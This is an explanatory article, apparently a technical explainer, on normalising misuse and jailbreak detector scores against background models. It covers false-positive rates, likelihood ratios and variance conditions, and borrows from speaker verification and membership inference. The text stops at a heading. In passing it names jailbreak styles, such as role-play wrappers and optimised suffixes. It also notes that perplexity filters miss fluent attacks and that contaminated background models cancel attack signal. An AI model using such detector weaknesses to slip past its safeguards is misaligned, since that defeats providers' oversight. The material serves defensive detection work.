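# Score normalisation against background models in misuse and jailbreak detection

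## What does it mean to normalise a detector's score against a background model?

Companies that offer language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around that training, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. Misuse is broader and covers every attempt to use the model for harm, including undisguised requests. Because refusal training sometimes fails, a provider may also run a detector, a program that gives each prompt or reply a score for how suspicious it looks. If the score is high enough, the provider can block the reply, flag the account or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

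Nearly all traffic is harmless, but some harmless text looks bad. A pharmacist's question about fatal drug interactions may contain more alarming words than a real request for help with a crime. Score normalisation tries to correct for this by also scoring the prompt with a background model, which is a model of ordinary inputs. The detector's score then counts only to the extent that it is higher than expected from the background model's score.

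### What the detectors measure

Text classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless writing. OpenAI's Moderation API is one that outside developers can query. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, but does not disclose the threshold used to set the flag.

A perplexity filter needs no examples of harmful prompts. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Improbable text has high perplexity, so the filter catches machine-made strings of characters but tends to miss attacks in fluent prose. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter against twelve families of jailbreak on four language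 models, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On three of the models, the filter caught every prompt from one suffix attack, but averaged over all twelve families it caught between 8.5% and 17.1% of prompts.

A probe is instead a small classifier whose input is the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the language model is Llama 3.1 8B, left unchanged. The probe is a six-layer network that takes the 4,096 activations of the model's final layer at the prompt's last token and outputs a label of harmful or benign.

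### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every detector gives an input x a score s(x), and here a higher score always means more suspicious. The provider picks a threshold and flags x when s(x) exceeds it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks or misuse attempts that it flags. An operating point is the threshold in use, identified by its FPR. For example, "TPR at 1% FPR" means the TPR at the threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs.

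The true positive rate (TPR) measures the share of misuse attempts a detector catches, not how much harm it prevents. Tehabsim and colleagues manually reviewed 40 replies that an automated benchmark had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

As the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, both rates rise from 0 to 1. Plotting TPR against FPR at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it can mislead badly. The region below 1% FPR covers only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that catches no attacks there can still have an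 AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with stored benign and malicious ones, against a suffix attack on Llama 2. Its AUROC was 0.942. At an FPR of 5.4% it caught 11.4% of the attacks, and at 7.6% it caught all of them. Most of the attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold for a 5.4% FPR, so the AUROC was high even though a system using that threshold would miss them.

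### Why a low false-positive rate governs everything

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, 100 of which are misuse, and its detector has a TPR of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. At a 1% FPR, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is then 0.9%, and a reviewer would read more than a hundred harmless prompts for each case of misuse. At a 0.05% FPR and the same TPR, false alarms fall to about 500 and precision rises to 15%.

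In general, if π is the share of misuse in the traffic,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, the last term is much larger than the others. Raising the TPR in the example from 90% to 100%, with the FPR still at 1%, would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. With the TPR at 90%, reaching 50% precision would require an FPR of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless prompts.

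Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about intrusion detectors for computer networks. He argued that the false-alarm rate limits such a system and that, under reasonable assumptions, it must fall to about 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable. In the invented example, that rate would produce ten false alarms alongside the 90 hits.

The rate of misuse depends on what counts as misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use. At that rate, about 89% of the flags from the detector above would be correct at 1% FPR, and the problem would look mild. But the 8% presumably includes a lot of rudeness and mischief. For a provider looking for attempts at mass harm or skilled jailbreaks, π is far smaller.

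Measured results also show precision falling as attacks become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At 0.1% of cases, the estimated precision fell to 0.4%. Precision also depended on the mix of harmless cases. With attacks still at 2%, it was 11.7% when every harmless case was plainly benign and 3.9% when every one was a hard negative, which the detector flags more readily. Normalisation aims to reduce this variation, which comes from differences among harmless inputs. Because rare attacks make even a low false-positive rate matter, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which follows jailbreak detection as traffic changes, measures the true-positive rate at false-positive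 rates as low as 0.1%.

### Rescaling, calibration and normalisation

People use the word "normalise" for several operations on scores, and most of them cannot help with any of this.

Rescaling applies the same increasing function to every score. The function might divide each score by ten, subtract the average score of all inputs and divide by the standard deviation, or use an S-shaped curve to map any number into the range from 0 to 1. The rescaled scores may be easier to read, but the inputs keep the same ranking, so the ROC curve does not change.

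Threshold calibration sets the cut-off from the scores of benign prompts. For a target FPR of α, the provider puts the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores; with α at 1%, 99% of them do not exceed it. This selects a point on the ROC curve without changing the curve. Very low targets need a lot of data. At 0.05%, only one benign prompt in 2,000 should exceed the threshold, so a calibration set of a few hundred is too small to estimate it.

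Score normalisation corrects each score by an amount that depends on the input. In its plainest form the corrected score is

s′(x) = s(x) − b(x),

where b(x) is the background model's score for that same x. Because b differs from one prompt to the next, the order can change, and with it the ROC curve.

Three prompts, again with invented scores, make the difference plain.

| Prompt | Detector score | Divided by 10 | Background score | Normalised score |
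|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist's long question about fatal drug interactions | 7.0 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| A one-line request for a phishing email | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| A question about a soup recipe | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The detector scores the pharmacist above the phisher, and neither dividing the scores by ten nor calibrating them fixes this. A threshold of 6 flags only the pharmacist, a threshold of 4 flags both, and no threshold flags only the phisher. Once the background score is subtracted, a threshold of 1 flags only the phisher. The background model gave the pharmacist's question 6.5 because ordinary clinical writing also scores high. Subtracting the background score is meant to remove nuisance variation, which means differences between inputs, such as length, topic and jargon, that change the score but have nothing to do with harm.

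Normalisation can change the ranking of requests without improving it. Phishing emails imitate ordinary business mail, so the background model could also score the phishing request highly. If it had given that request 4.8, the corrected score would have been 0.2, the same as the soup request's. The subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including signs of harm.

Detectors that work by comparison are a further source of confusion because they use stored data for two purposes. The reference set holds the examples that the detector compares with an input to compute its score, while calibration data serve only to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish the two because changing the reference set can reorder the inputs by score, whereas changing the calibration data only moves the threshold.

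### Two arrangements and their signs

Published methods pair the models in two ways, and the signs are easy to get wrong.

The misuse-against-benign arrangement takes a score for resemblance to misuse and subtracts a score for resemblance to benign traffic. With probabilities, this is

log p_misuse(x) − log p_benign(x),

the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, that is, of the probability of x under one model divided by its probability under another. High values are suspicious. If both models were exactly right, a classical theorem would make this the best possible score at any given FPR.

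When a score uses distances instead of probabilities, the order of the terms is reversed, because a distance grows as the fit gets worse. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text, and represents each input as a point computed from the model's internal activations. One of its two detectors computes a contrastive score by taking the distance from the input to its 50th-nearest benign example and subtracting the distance to its 50th-nearest malicious one. The score is high when the input is far from benign examples and near malicious ones, and the paper presents it as an approximation to the likelihood ratio above.

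The benign-against-general arrangement has no model of misuse. It takes the score of a model fitted to the expected, benign inputs and subtracts the score of a much more general model:

log p_benign(x) − log p_general(x).

Here low values are suspicious. The pattern comes from work on out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing inputs unlike a system's training data. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. The plain likelihood from a model of known bacteria barely separated familiar from unfamiliar DNA (AUROC 0.626), because it depended heavily on a sequence's proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria of all kinds.

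Ren and colleagues' correction assumes that each input has a background part, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part specific to the known classes. If the two parts are independent, the log-likelihood is the sum of a term for each. If both models also fit the background part equally well, subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from the original model's cancels the background term and leaves only the semantic part. To get a model that captures mainly the background, they trained a second copy on corrupted sequences, typically with 10% to 20% of the letters replaced at random. Neither condition holds exactly, and the second is more sensitive to violations because any difference in how the two models fit the background carries directly into the corrected score.

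Activation-based scores can be normalised in the same way. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of each known class, and another to all the training data, ignoring class labels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a distribution, relative to its spread. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) summarises the method's score as the difference between the class-specific and global distances. Class distance minus global distance is high for suspicious inputs.

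For text, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability of a text under a general pretrained language model by its probability under the same model after further training on the expected kind of text. That is the benign-against-general arrangement turned upside down, so that high means suspicious. Written this way round, both arrangements have one form,

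log q(x) − log p_benign(x),

and differ only in q. If q is a model of misuse, the score measures resemblance to known harm, and someone has to supply examples of it. If q is a general language model, no such examples are necessary, but the score measures only how much better x fits language at large than it fits the service's usual traffic. A harmless question on a new subject does that too. The term "background model" shifts between the two as well: it means the benign model when q is a model of misuse, and the general model in the arrangement of Ren and colleagues.

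### How one-class detection differs

A one-class detector models only benign inputs and flags whatever fits that model badly, with no second model to correct the score. In the notation above, it uses log p_benign(x) without an informative q. Zhang and colleagues point out that using the plain likelihood amounts to assuming that unwanted inputs are spread evenly over all possible strings. This assumption suits chatbot misuse poorly, because almost all possible strings are gibberish and people who misuse a chatbot mostly write sentences.

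One-class detectors can nonetheless do well. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts, measures how a new text lies among its neighbours under three text encoders, and flags atypical texts. On OffensEval, a test set of offensive language, its FPR at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts was 2.0%, against 75.2% for the best rival. The safe texts in that comparison came from a held-out part of the collection that supplied the training prompts, which makes the task easier than it would be on live traffic. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

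By contrast, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* argues that one-class detectors treat unfamiliar prompts as malicious, and so reject legitimate prompts of kinds they were not fitted to. One of its experiments shows how an evaluation can hide this problem. A simple one-class detector, fitted to 414 benign examples, reached an AUROC of 99.4%, higher than every purpose-built jailbreak detector in the comparison. But the benign test examples were the remaining fifth of the same dataset, so the test included no unfamiliar kinds of benign prompt.

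Zhang and colleagues compared an uncorrected likelihood with both arrangements for spam detection, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three collections of messages. Such comparisons on the same data are rare. The figures are false-positive rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the spam.

| Score | SMS | SpamAssassin | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, no correction | 8.8% | 9.6% | 79.8% |
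| General model against model of legitimate mail | 48.7% | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Spam model against model of legitimate mail | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The general background model cuts the false positive rate on the Enron emails from four in five to about one in twenty-five, but makes it more than five times as high on the text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to spammers deliberately misspelling words to get past filters. These messages are not natural language, so a model of natural language represents them poorly. It also assigns the misspellings low probability, so subtracting its score removes the best clue.

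The spam-trained pair does well everywhere, though partly because of the spam examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained as an ordinary classifier on the same labelled data, had false-positive rates of 0.4%, 0.0% and 0.1%. A rate that rounds to 0.0% can be as high as 0.05%, which meant 500 false alarms in the invented service above.

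## When does normalising lower the false-positive rate?

Subtracting a background score removes some harmless variation but may also remove some of the signal. For a given share of attacks caught, the false-positive rate falls if the first loss is larger than the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) covers the ideal case, in which the provider knows exactly how probable every input is under both benign traffic and misuse. Real background models are less accurate, and simple algebra gives the point at which subtracting their scores starts to raise the false-positive rate.

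### The best possible score

The theorem is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose each input comes from one of two known distributions, p_benign or p_misuse, and the provider will accept an FPR of at most α. Then no test has a higher TPR than the one that flags x whenever

p_misuse(x) / p_benign(x) > t,

where t is the value that makes the FPR exactly α.

Flagging an input x adds p_benign(x) to the false-positive rate and p_misuse(x) to the TPR. To get the highest TPR while keeping the false-positive rate within α, the provider flags inputs in descending order of p_misuse(x)/p_benign(x) until the false-positive rate reaches α. Any other test with the same false-positive rate replaces some of these inputs with others that add less to the TPR for the same increase in the false-positive rate.

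The rarity of misuse doesn't affect this order. If a share π of traffic is misuse and an input has likelihood ratio r, the probability that it is misuse is πr / (πr + 1 − π), which rises with r whatever π is. But the rarer misuse is, the larger r must be for an input to be as likely misuse as not. In the invented service with 100 misuse prompts in a million, r must reach about 10,000.

The lemma requires both distributions to be known and fixed. Misuse covers many kinds of request, each with its own distribution, and the best test for one kind may be a poor test for another. These distributions can also shift, because attackers can change their prompts in response to the detector. For benign traffic, a provider has only a sample and a model fitted to it.

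In *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021) study what happens when a likelihood-ratio test uses the wrong distributions on long sequences of independent symbols. With the right distributions and a suitable threshold, both error rates shrink exponentially as the sequence grows. With the wrong ones, they can shrink more slowly or not at all. Their analysis implies that if real benign data lie closer to the test's misuse model than to its benign model, and the threshold on the log-ratio is zero, the FPR approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer. The tokens of a prompt are not independent, so the exact rates don't apply to language, but a wrong model's errors still have more chances to accumulate in a longer prompt.

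A background model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, provided its errors don't change the order in which the likelihood ratio ranks inputs. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that if both wrong distributions are particular blends of the two true ones, the test can still achieve the best trade-off between false positives and misses, though at a different threshold, because the wrong ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the right one.

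### Every correction contains a guess about misuse

Out-of-distribution detection usually fits a model to familiar data only, with no explicit model of the second distribution in the ratio. Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that methods that appear to use only one distribution always include an implicit proxy for the other.

They begin with a case in which likelihood fails even though the model of familiar data is perfect. Familiar data come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar data from a much narrower one, also centred at 0. The narrow data sit where the model's density is highest, so on average they get a higher likelihood than the familiar data. If the narrow curve has standard deviation 0.1, a detector that flags low likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing. A detector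 that uses the true likelihood ratio flags values near 0 instead and has an AUROC of 0.94. Even so, it catches only 10% of the unfamiliar data at 1% FPR, and the lemma guarantees that no test does better.

Zhang and Wischik then identify the proxies used in published methods. The table lists the main ones, with signs chosen so that a high score is suspicious.

| Score | Implied proxy for unwanted inputs |
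|---|---|
| −log p_benign(x) | All inputs equally probable |
| log p_general(x) − log p_benign(x) | A broad collection of other data |
| log p_corrupted(x) − log p_benign(x) | Benign data with its meaning scrambled |
| −L(x) − log₂ p_benign(x), where L(x) is the compressed size of x in bits | Inputs that compress well |
| log p_local(x) − log p_benign(x), where p_local sees only small patches | Inputs with familiar detail but no familiar overall structure |
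| Entropy of a classifier's predicted labels | Benign inputs, reweighted towards those with uncertain labels |

The third row is the DNA method of Ren and colleagues. The last row shows that recasting a detector as a likelihood ratio proves little by itself, because almost any score s(x) can be recast this way, including the scores of bad detectors. If the proxy is defined as proportional to p_benign(x) × exp(s(x)), its log-ratio to p_benign is s(x) plus a constant. The detector's quality depends on whether the proxy resembles the misuse that actually arrives.

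Zhang and Wischik leave open which proxies work against many kinds of unwanted input. They note earlier evidence that real outside data makes a better proxy than altered copies of the familiar data, and suggest this is because real data has more in common with the test cases. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise report that methods trained on altered inputs fail on some unfamiliar datasets.

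The model of benign data is also an approximation. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example of fitting a single bell curve to data with more than one mode. The best-fitting curve peaks at 0, so the model gives its highest likelihood to a value highly atypical of the data. A benign model for a chatbot could fail in the same way if it averaged over, say, programming questions and love letters, and gave high probability to odd mixtures of the two.

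### The variance condition

Most practical background models are too rough for the lemma to say much about them, so it is easier to ask directly what subtraction does to the scores. Let s be the detector's score and b the background estimate of what that score would be if the input were harmless. Among benign inputs,

Var(s − b) = Var(s) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(s, b).

The corrected scores are less spread out than the raw ones only if

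Cov(s, b) > Var(b) / 2.

Subtracting b reduces the variance of scores on benign prompts only if the best-fitting straight line of s against b for those prompts has a slope greater than one half. A positive correlation is not enough. If s and b have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4, subtracting b increases the variance by 20%.

A provider can avoid this by subtracting only a fraction of b. The corrected score s − λb has its smallest variance when λ equals the slope of that line. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between s and b, so it cannot increase. Estimating λ requires only benign data. However, variance describes the whole distribution, while a threshold at 0.1% FPR depends only on the top thousandth of benign scores. The threshold falls with the variance if scores are normally distributed, but in real scores a handful of prompts that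 the background model handles badly could raise the threshold even though the variance has fallen.

A narrower benign spread also does no good if the attacks move down with it. Suppose attacks raise the average of s by Δs and the average of b by Δb. After subtraction, the gap between the average attack and the average benign input is Δs − Δb. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread for attacks and benign inputs, the TPR at any given FPR depends only on the gap divided by the standard deviation. Normalising then helps exactly when

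(Δs − Δb) / SD(s − b) > Δs / SD(s).

Normalising is safest when the background score does not rise on attacks (Δb = 0). A small rise is tolerable if the spread shrinks enough to compensate.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 because of nuisance factors, such as topic and jargon, and with a standard deviation of 1 because of random noise. The two sources are independent and normally distributed, and an attack adds 4 points. Raw benign scores then have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations, or 7.36 points, above the benign average. The average attack scores only 4 points above that average, so the detector catches about 14% of attacks.

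We now add a background model that estimates the nuisance with an error of standard deviation 1. The covariance of s and b is 9 and the variance of b is 10, so the variance condition holds easily. Subtraction cancels the nuisance and leaves the two errors, with a combined variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The threshold for 1% FPR drops to 3.29, which is below the average attack score, and the detector catches about 69% of attacks. The raw detector would have to flag 22% of benign inputs to catch that many.

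Normalising improves detection proportionally more at lower false-positive rates. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the raw detector catches 3.4% of attacks and the normalised one catches 40%. But in the service with 100 misuse prompts in a million, the normalised detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching 40 misuse prompts.

How much normalisation helps depends on the quality of the background model.

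| Background error (standard deviation) | TPR at 1% FPR after subtraction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 9% |

At an error of 3, the background model adds exactly as much variation as it removes, so subtracting it has no benefit. At an error of 4, subtraction makes the detector worse. Subtracting only 0.36b, the best fraction in that case, would raise the TPR to 22%, so even a very poor background model contains some usable information.

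### When the background model covers harmful text

Suppose the background model with error 1 was fitted to traffic that included attacks, so that its estimate b also rises by 3 when an attack arrives. Subtraction then removes three of the attack's four points. The spread of benign scores and the threshold of 3.29 are unchanged, but the average attack scores 1 and the detector catches only 5% of attacks. If b rises by the full 4 points, the detector catches 1%, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. Normalised and raw scores catch the same share of attacks when b rises by about 2.2.

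Only a test that includes attacks would reveal this problem. On benign data, the variance condition holds and the spread has shrunk by more than half, as it did when normalisation was working.

With likelihoods, the damage depends on which model the background model is compared with. Say 1% of the data behind the background model is misuse, so that it represents 0.99 p_benign + 0.01 p_misuse. If the provider also has an exact model of misuse, an input with true ratio r gets the contaminated ratio r / (0.99 + 0.01r). This ratio still increases with r, so the ranking doesn't change, but it can never exceed 100. Two prompts with true ratios of 1,000 and 10,000 get contaminated ratios of 91 and 99. Small errors in the fitted models could easily reverse their order, and when misuse is as rare as in the invented service, decisions have to be made in this range.

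The contamination does more harm if the provider has no model of misuse and uses a general language model instead. The background model's probability for the prompt with r = 10,000 is then about 100 times what it should be, which lowers the prompt's log-ratio by 4.6. Ordinary benign prompts lose almost nothing, so harmful prompts fall in the ranking, and those more characteristic of misuse fall further.

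### A published condition, and what it leaves out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, ask when corrected scores are better than plain likelihood for finding unfamiliar data. They measure a score by the difference between its average on familiar data and its average on unfamiliar data. Subtracting a background model's log-likelihood changes this difference by

E_unfamiliar[log p_background(x)] − E_familiar[log p_background(x)].

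The correction therefore widens the gap only if the background model gives unfamiliar data a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data, and there is no general reason to expect this. Li and colleagues point out that a correction that helps with one pair of image collections can hurt when the familiar and unfamiliar collections are swapped. The compression method in the table above has the same weakness, because it widens the gap only if familiar inputs are, on average, harder to compress than unfamiliar ones.

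For normalising to help with a chatbot, the general language model would have to assign a higher probability to attacks than to the service's ordinary prompts. That is plausible for a fluent harmful request to a service whose normal traffic is full of specialist notation, but implausible for a string of odd characters from an optimisation program, which is improbable under any language model. The misspelt spam described earlier, where a general background model made detection worse, fits this pattern.

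But Li and colleagues' condition concerns only averages, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower false-positive rate. A provider has to check the spread of the scores as well as the gap. In the worked example, b had the same average on attacks and benign inputs, so the gap stayed at 4 points, yet the TPR rose from 14% to 69% because the spread shrank. Conversely, if a background model has an error of 4 and its score falls by half a point on attacks, the gap widens to 4.5, but the extra noise cuts the TPR to 11%.

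### Subtraction in membership inference

Some of the clearest measurements of subtraction come from privacy research. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. The usual clue is that models have lower loss (smaller prediction errors) on examples they were trained on. The false positives are mostly easy examples, on which any model does well. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore subtract the example's average score under reference models trained on similar data. They call this form of normalisation difficulty calibration.

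Normalising the loss raised AUROC from 0.542 to 0.648 on a set of credit records and from 0.676 to 0.731 on the image collection CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.903. The largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.707, came on CIFAR-100 when Watson and colleagues used the model's confidence as the score. Confidence ignores whether the prediction is correct, so a reference model that was confidently wrong about an example could cancel the score of a target model that was confidently right because it had trained on that example. This is the failure case again, in which normalising removes the signal along with the nuisance. Using ten reference models instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.05, which is consistent with averaging reducing the error in b.

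He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, examine when subtraction fails. If the randomness in training the target and reference models is independent, the variance of an example's corrected score is the sum of the variances of the two models' scores, just as the two errors added up in the worked example. Some non-members therefore get high corrected scores by chance. The raw score would easily have dismissed non-members with a loss of at least 1, but subtraction sharply raised the scores of about half of them, some to above 7.

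The table shows their results for one type of image classifier on four collections. Each cell gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR, followed by the AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.0%, 0.643 | 0.1%, 0.866 | 0.1%, 0.660 | 0.1%, 0.552 |
| Subtraction | 1.4%, 0.629 | 2.0%, 0.750 | 1.3%, 0.645 | 1.2%, 0.566 |
| Fitted bell curve (LiRA) | 2.2%, 0.534 | 11.5%, 0.807 | 3.6%, 0.547 | 1.0%, 0.500 |
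| Raw and subtracted scores together (RAPID) | 5.1%, 0.776 | 18.8%, 0.958 | 4.9%, 0.799 | 2.9%, 0.618 |

Subtraction improved detection at 0.1% FPR on all four collections but lowered AUROC on three of them. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have rejected a correction that helps at a very low FPR. RAPID, the method He and colleagues propose, gives both the raw and the subtracted score to a small neural network, which can learn to disregard a high subtracted score when the raw score is very low. A misuse detector could likewise disregard a high subtracted score when the raw score suggests the prompt is harmless.

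### Dividing by the background spread

Subtraction treats a corrected score of 3 as equally suspicious everywhere. But benign scores may vary more on some subjects than on others, and a 3 might be routine in toxicology and extraordinary in cookery. Z-scoring allows for this by dividing by the spread σ(x) of benign scores for inputs like x:

z(x) = (s(x) − b(x)) / σ(x).

If σ is the same for every input, the division is mere rescaling. It adds something to subtraction only when σ varies.

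Suppose that after subtraction, benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 on everyday subjects, which make up 90% of traffic, and 3 on technical subjects, which make up the other 10%. Attacks add 4 points and are split between subjects in the same proportions. With subtraction alone, a threshold of about 3.85 gives an overall FPR of 1%, and the detector catches 55% of attacks. It flags about one in ten benign technical prompts, which account for nearly all the false alarms. Z-scoring brings the FPR to 1% on both kinds of subject and raises the overall TPR to 87%.

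This improvement comes with worse detection on technical subjects. The TPR there falls from 52% to 16%, because benign scores vary much more and an attack has to stand out from them. If the misuse that worries a provider most is concentrated in chemistry or computer security, z-scoring could make the detector worse at catching it, even as the overall figures improve.

The spread is also hard to estimate from few examples. If a provider estimates both the centre and the spread from five benign scores, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normally distributed benign scores flags about 5%, because the estimated spread is sometimes much too small. Calibrating the threshold on separate benign data would bring the rate back to 1%, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

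LiRA is the closest thing to a test of z-scoring in He and colleagues' comparison. It fits a bell curve to the scores that reference models give an example, then measures how extreme the target model's score is on that curve. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA did better than subtraction on three of the four datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where it identified 11.5% of members and subtraction identified 2.0%. However, LiRA used 128 reference models and subtraction used only four, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dividing by the spread and how much came from a better background estimate.

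## How do language inputs differ from those of other detection domains?

In the 1990s, engineers corrected scores against background models in systems that verified speakers' identities over the telephone. Researchers later applied the same idea to images and DNA. In all three fields, scores shifted with something easy to measure but unrelated to what was being detected, such as the type of telephone. Language rarely has such a simple nuisance factor, and harmless text varies much more than harmless inputs in those fields.

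### Speaker verification

A speaker verification system receives a recording x and a claimed identity. It accepts the claim if x fits a model of that person's voice sufficiently better than a model of other people's voices, using the score

log p_speaker(x) − log p_others(x).

*Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models* (Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn, 2000) describes two ways to get the second model. One is to keep separate models of several other speakers and combine their likelihoods, for example by averaging them. This works best with a different set of speakers for each customer, which is hard to manage when there are many customers. The other is to train a single model, the universal background model, on the pooled speech of many people and use it for every customer.

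Their system divides a recording into overlapping slices of 20 milliseconds and describes each slice with a short list of numbers. The universal background model is a mixture of 2,048 bell curves over these lists, each roughly covering one broad kind of speech sound. Reynolds and colleagues fitted half of the curves to an hour of men's speech and half to an hour of women's. In their experience, six hours of speech from the same group of speakers gave no better results than one.

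To model a customer's voice, the system copies the background model and moves its curves towards two minutes of the customer's speech. If n slices of that speech belong to a curve, the curve's new centre is a weighted average of the customer's sound and the old centre, with weight n/(n + 16) on the customer's. With 16 slices, the curve moves halfway. A curve for a sound missing from the two minutes stays where it was, so if that sound turns up in a later call, both models give it about the same probability and it adds roughly zero to the score. A model trained only on the two minutes would give the new sound a low probability, which would lower the genuine speaker's score. Reynolds and colleagues suggest this as one reason adapted models did better than separately trained ones.

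In speaker verification, the claimed speaker takes the place of misuse and everyone else takes the place of benign traffic. A false acceptance, in which the system accepts an impostor, therefore corresponds to a false positive. An impostor belongs to the background class and has to raise the score by sounding like one particular person, whereas someone misusing a chatbot belongs to the target class and has to lower the score, which many different disguises might achieve. Reynolds and colleagues tested neither kind of cheating, because the "impostors" in their evaluations were people of the same sex as the claimed speaker making ordinary telephone calls.

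### Handsets, Z-norm and T-norm

Even with a background model, the scores depended on the telephone. Handsets of the time had either a carbon-button or an electret microphone, and each type distorted voices differently. Reynolds and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the microphone type from the sound of the call. They then scored 200 impostor recordings of each type, for each sex, against the customers' models and calculated the average and standard deviation for each customer and microphone type. When a real call came in, the system subtracted the matching average from the call's score and divided the result by the matching standard deviation.

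This method, called H-norm, improved results at every threshold in the 1999 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. But the system still did much worse when a customer called on a different type of handset from the one used in training.

Two more general methods, Z-norm and T-norm, don't need a handset classifier. Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005), in *A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques*, set out their formulas side by side. If s(m, x) is the score of recording x under the model of speaker m, then

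Z-norm: (s(m, x) − μ_m) / σ_m

T-norm: (s(m, x) − μ_x) / σ_x.

For Z-norm, μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that model m gives to a collection of impostor recordings, which the system can compute in advance. *Score Normalization for Text-Independent Speaker Verification Systems* (Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas, 2000) introduced T-norm, in which the system runs the incoming recording x through the models of several other speakers. The mean and standard deviation of those scores are μ_x and σ_x.

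A bank with thousands of customers has thousands of models, some of which produce higher scores than others for everybody. Z-norm puts the scores on a common scale so that one threshold works for all the models. Mirghafori and Heck (2002) used a method based on Z-norm to set thresholds automatically, so that a deployed system would keep to a specified false-acceptance rate. But a provider with a single misuse detector has only one model m, so μ_m and σ_m are constants and Z-norm rescales the scores without changing the ranking of prompts. Z-norm could help a provider that ran a separate detector for each category of harm and flagged a prompt on its highest score.

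T-norm can change the ranking even with one detector, because μ_x and σ_x depend on the input. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to also score each prompt with models of various harmless kinds of text, and to count the misuse score only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. A long prompt full of technical terms might get high scores from all the models, and T-norm would correct for that.

Mariéthoz and Bengio show that both methods fit a framework that assumes genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and they note that real scores may not. *The awe and mystery of t-norm* (Navratil and Ramaswamy, 2003) starts from the common observation that T-norm tilts the curve relating false acceptances to misses. T-norm can therefore help more at some operating points than at others, so a provider that cares about 0.1% FPR would have to test it at that rate.

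### How closely the background has to match

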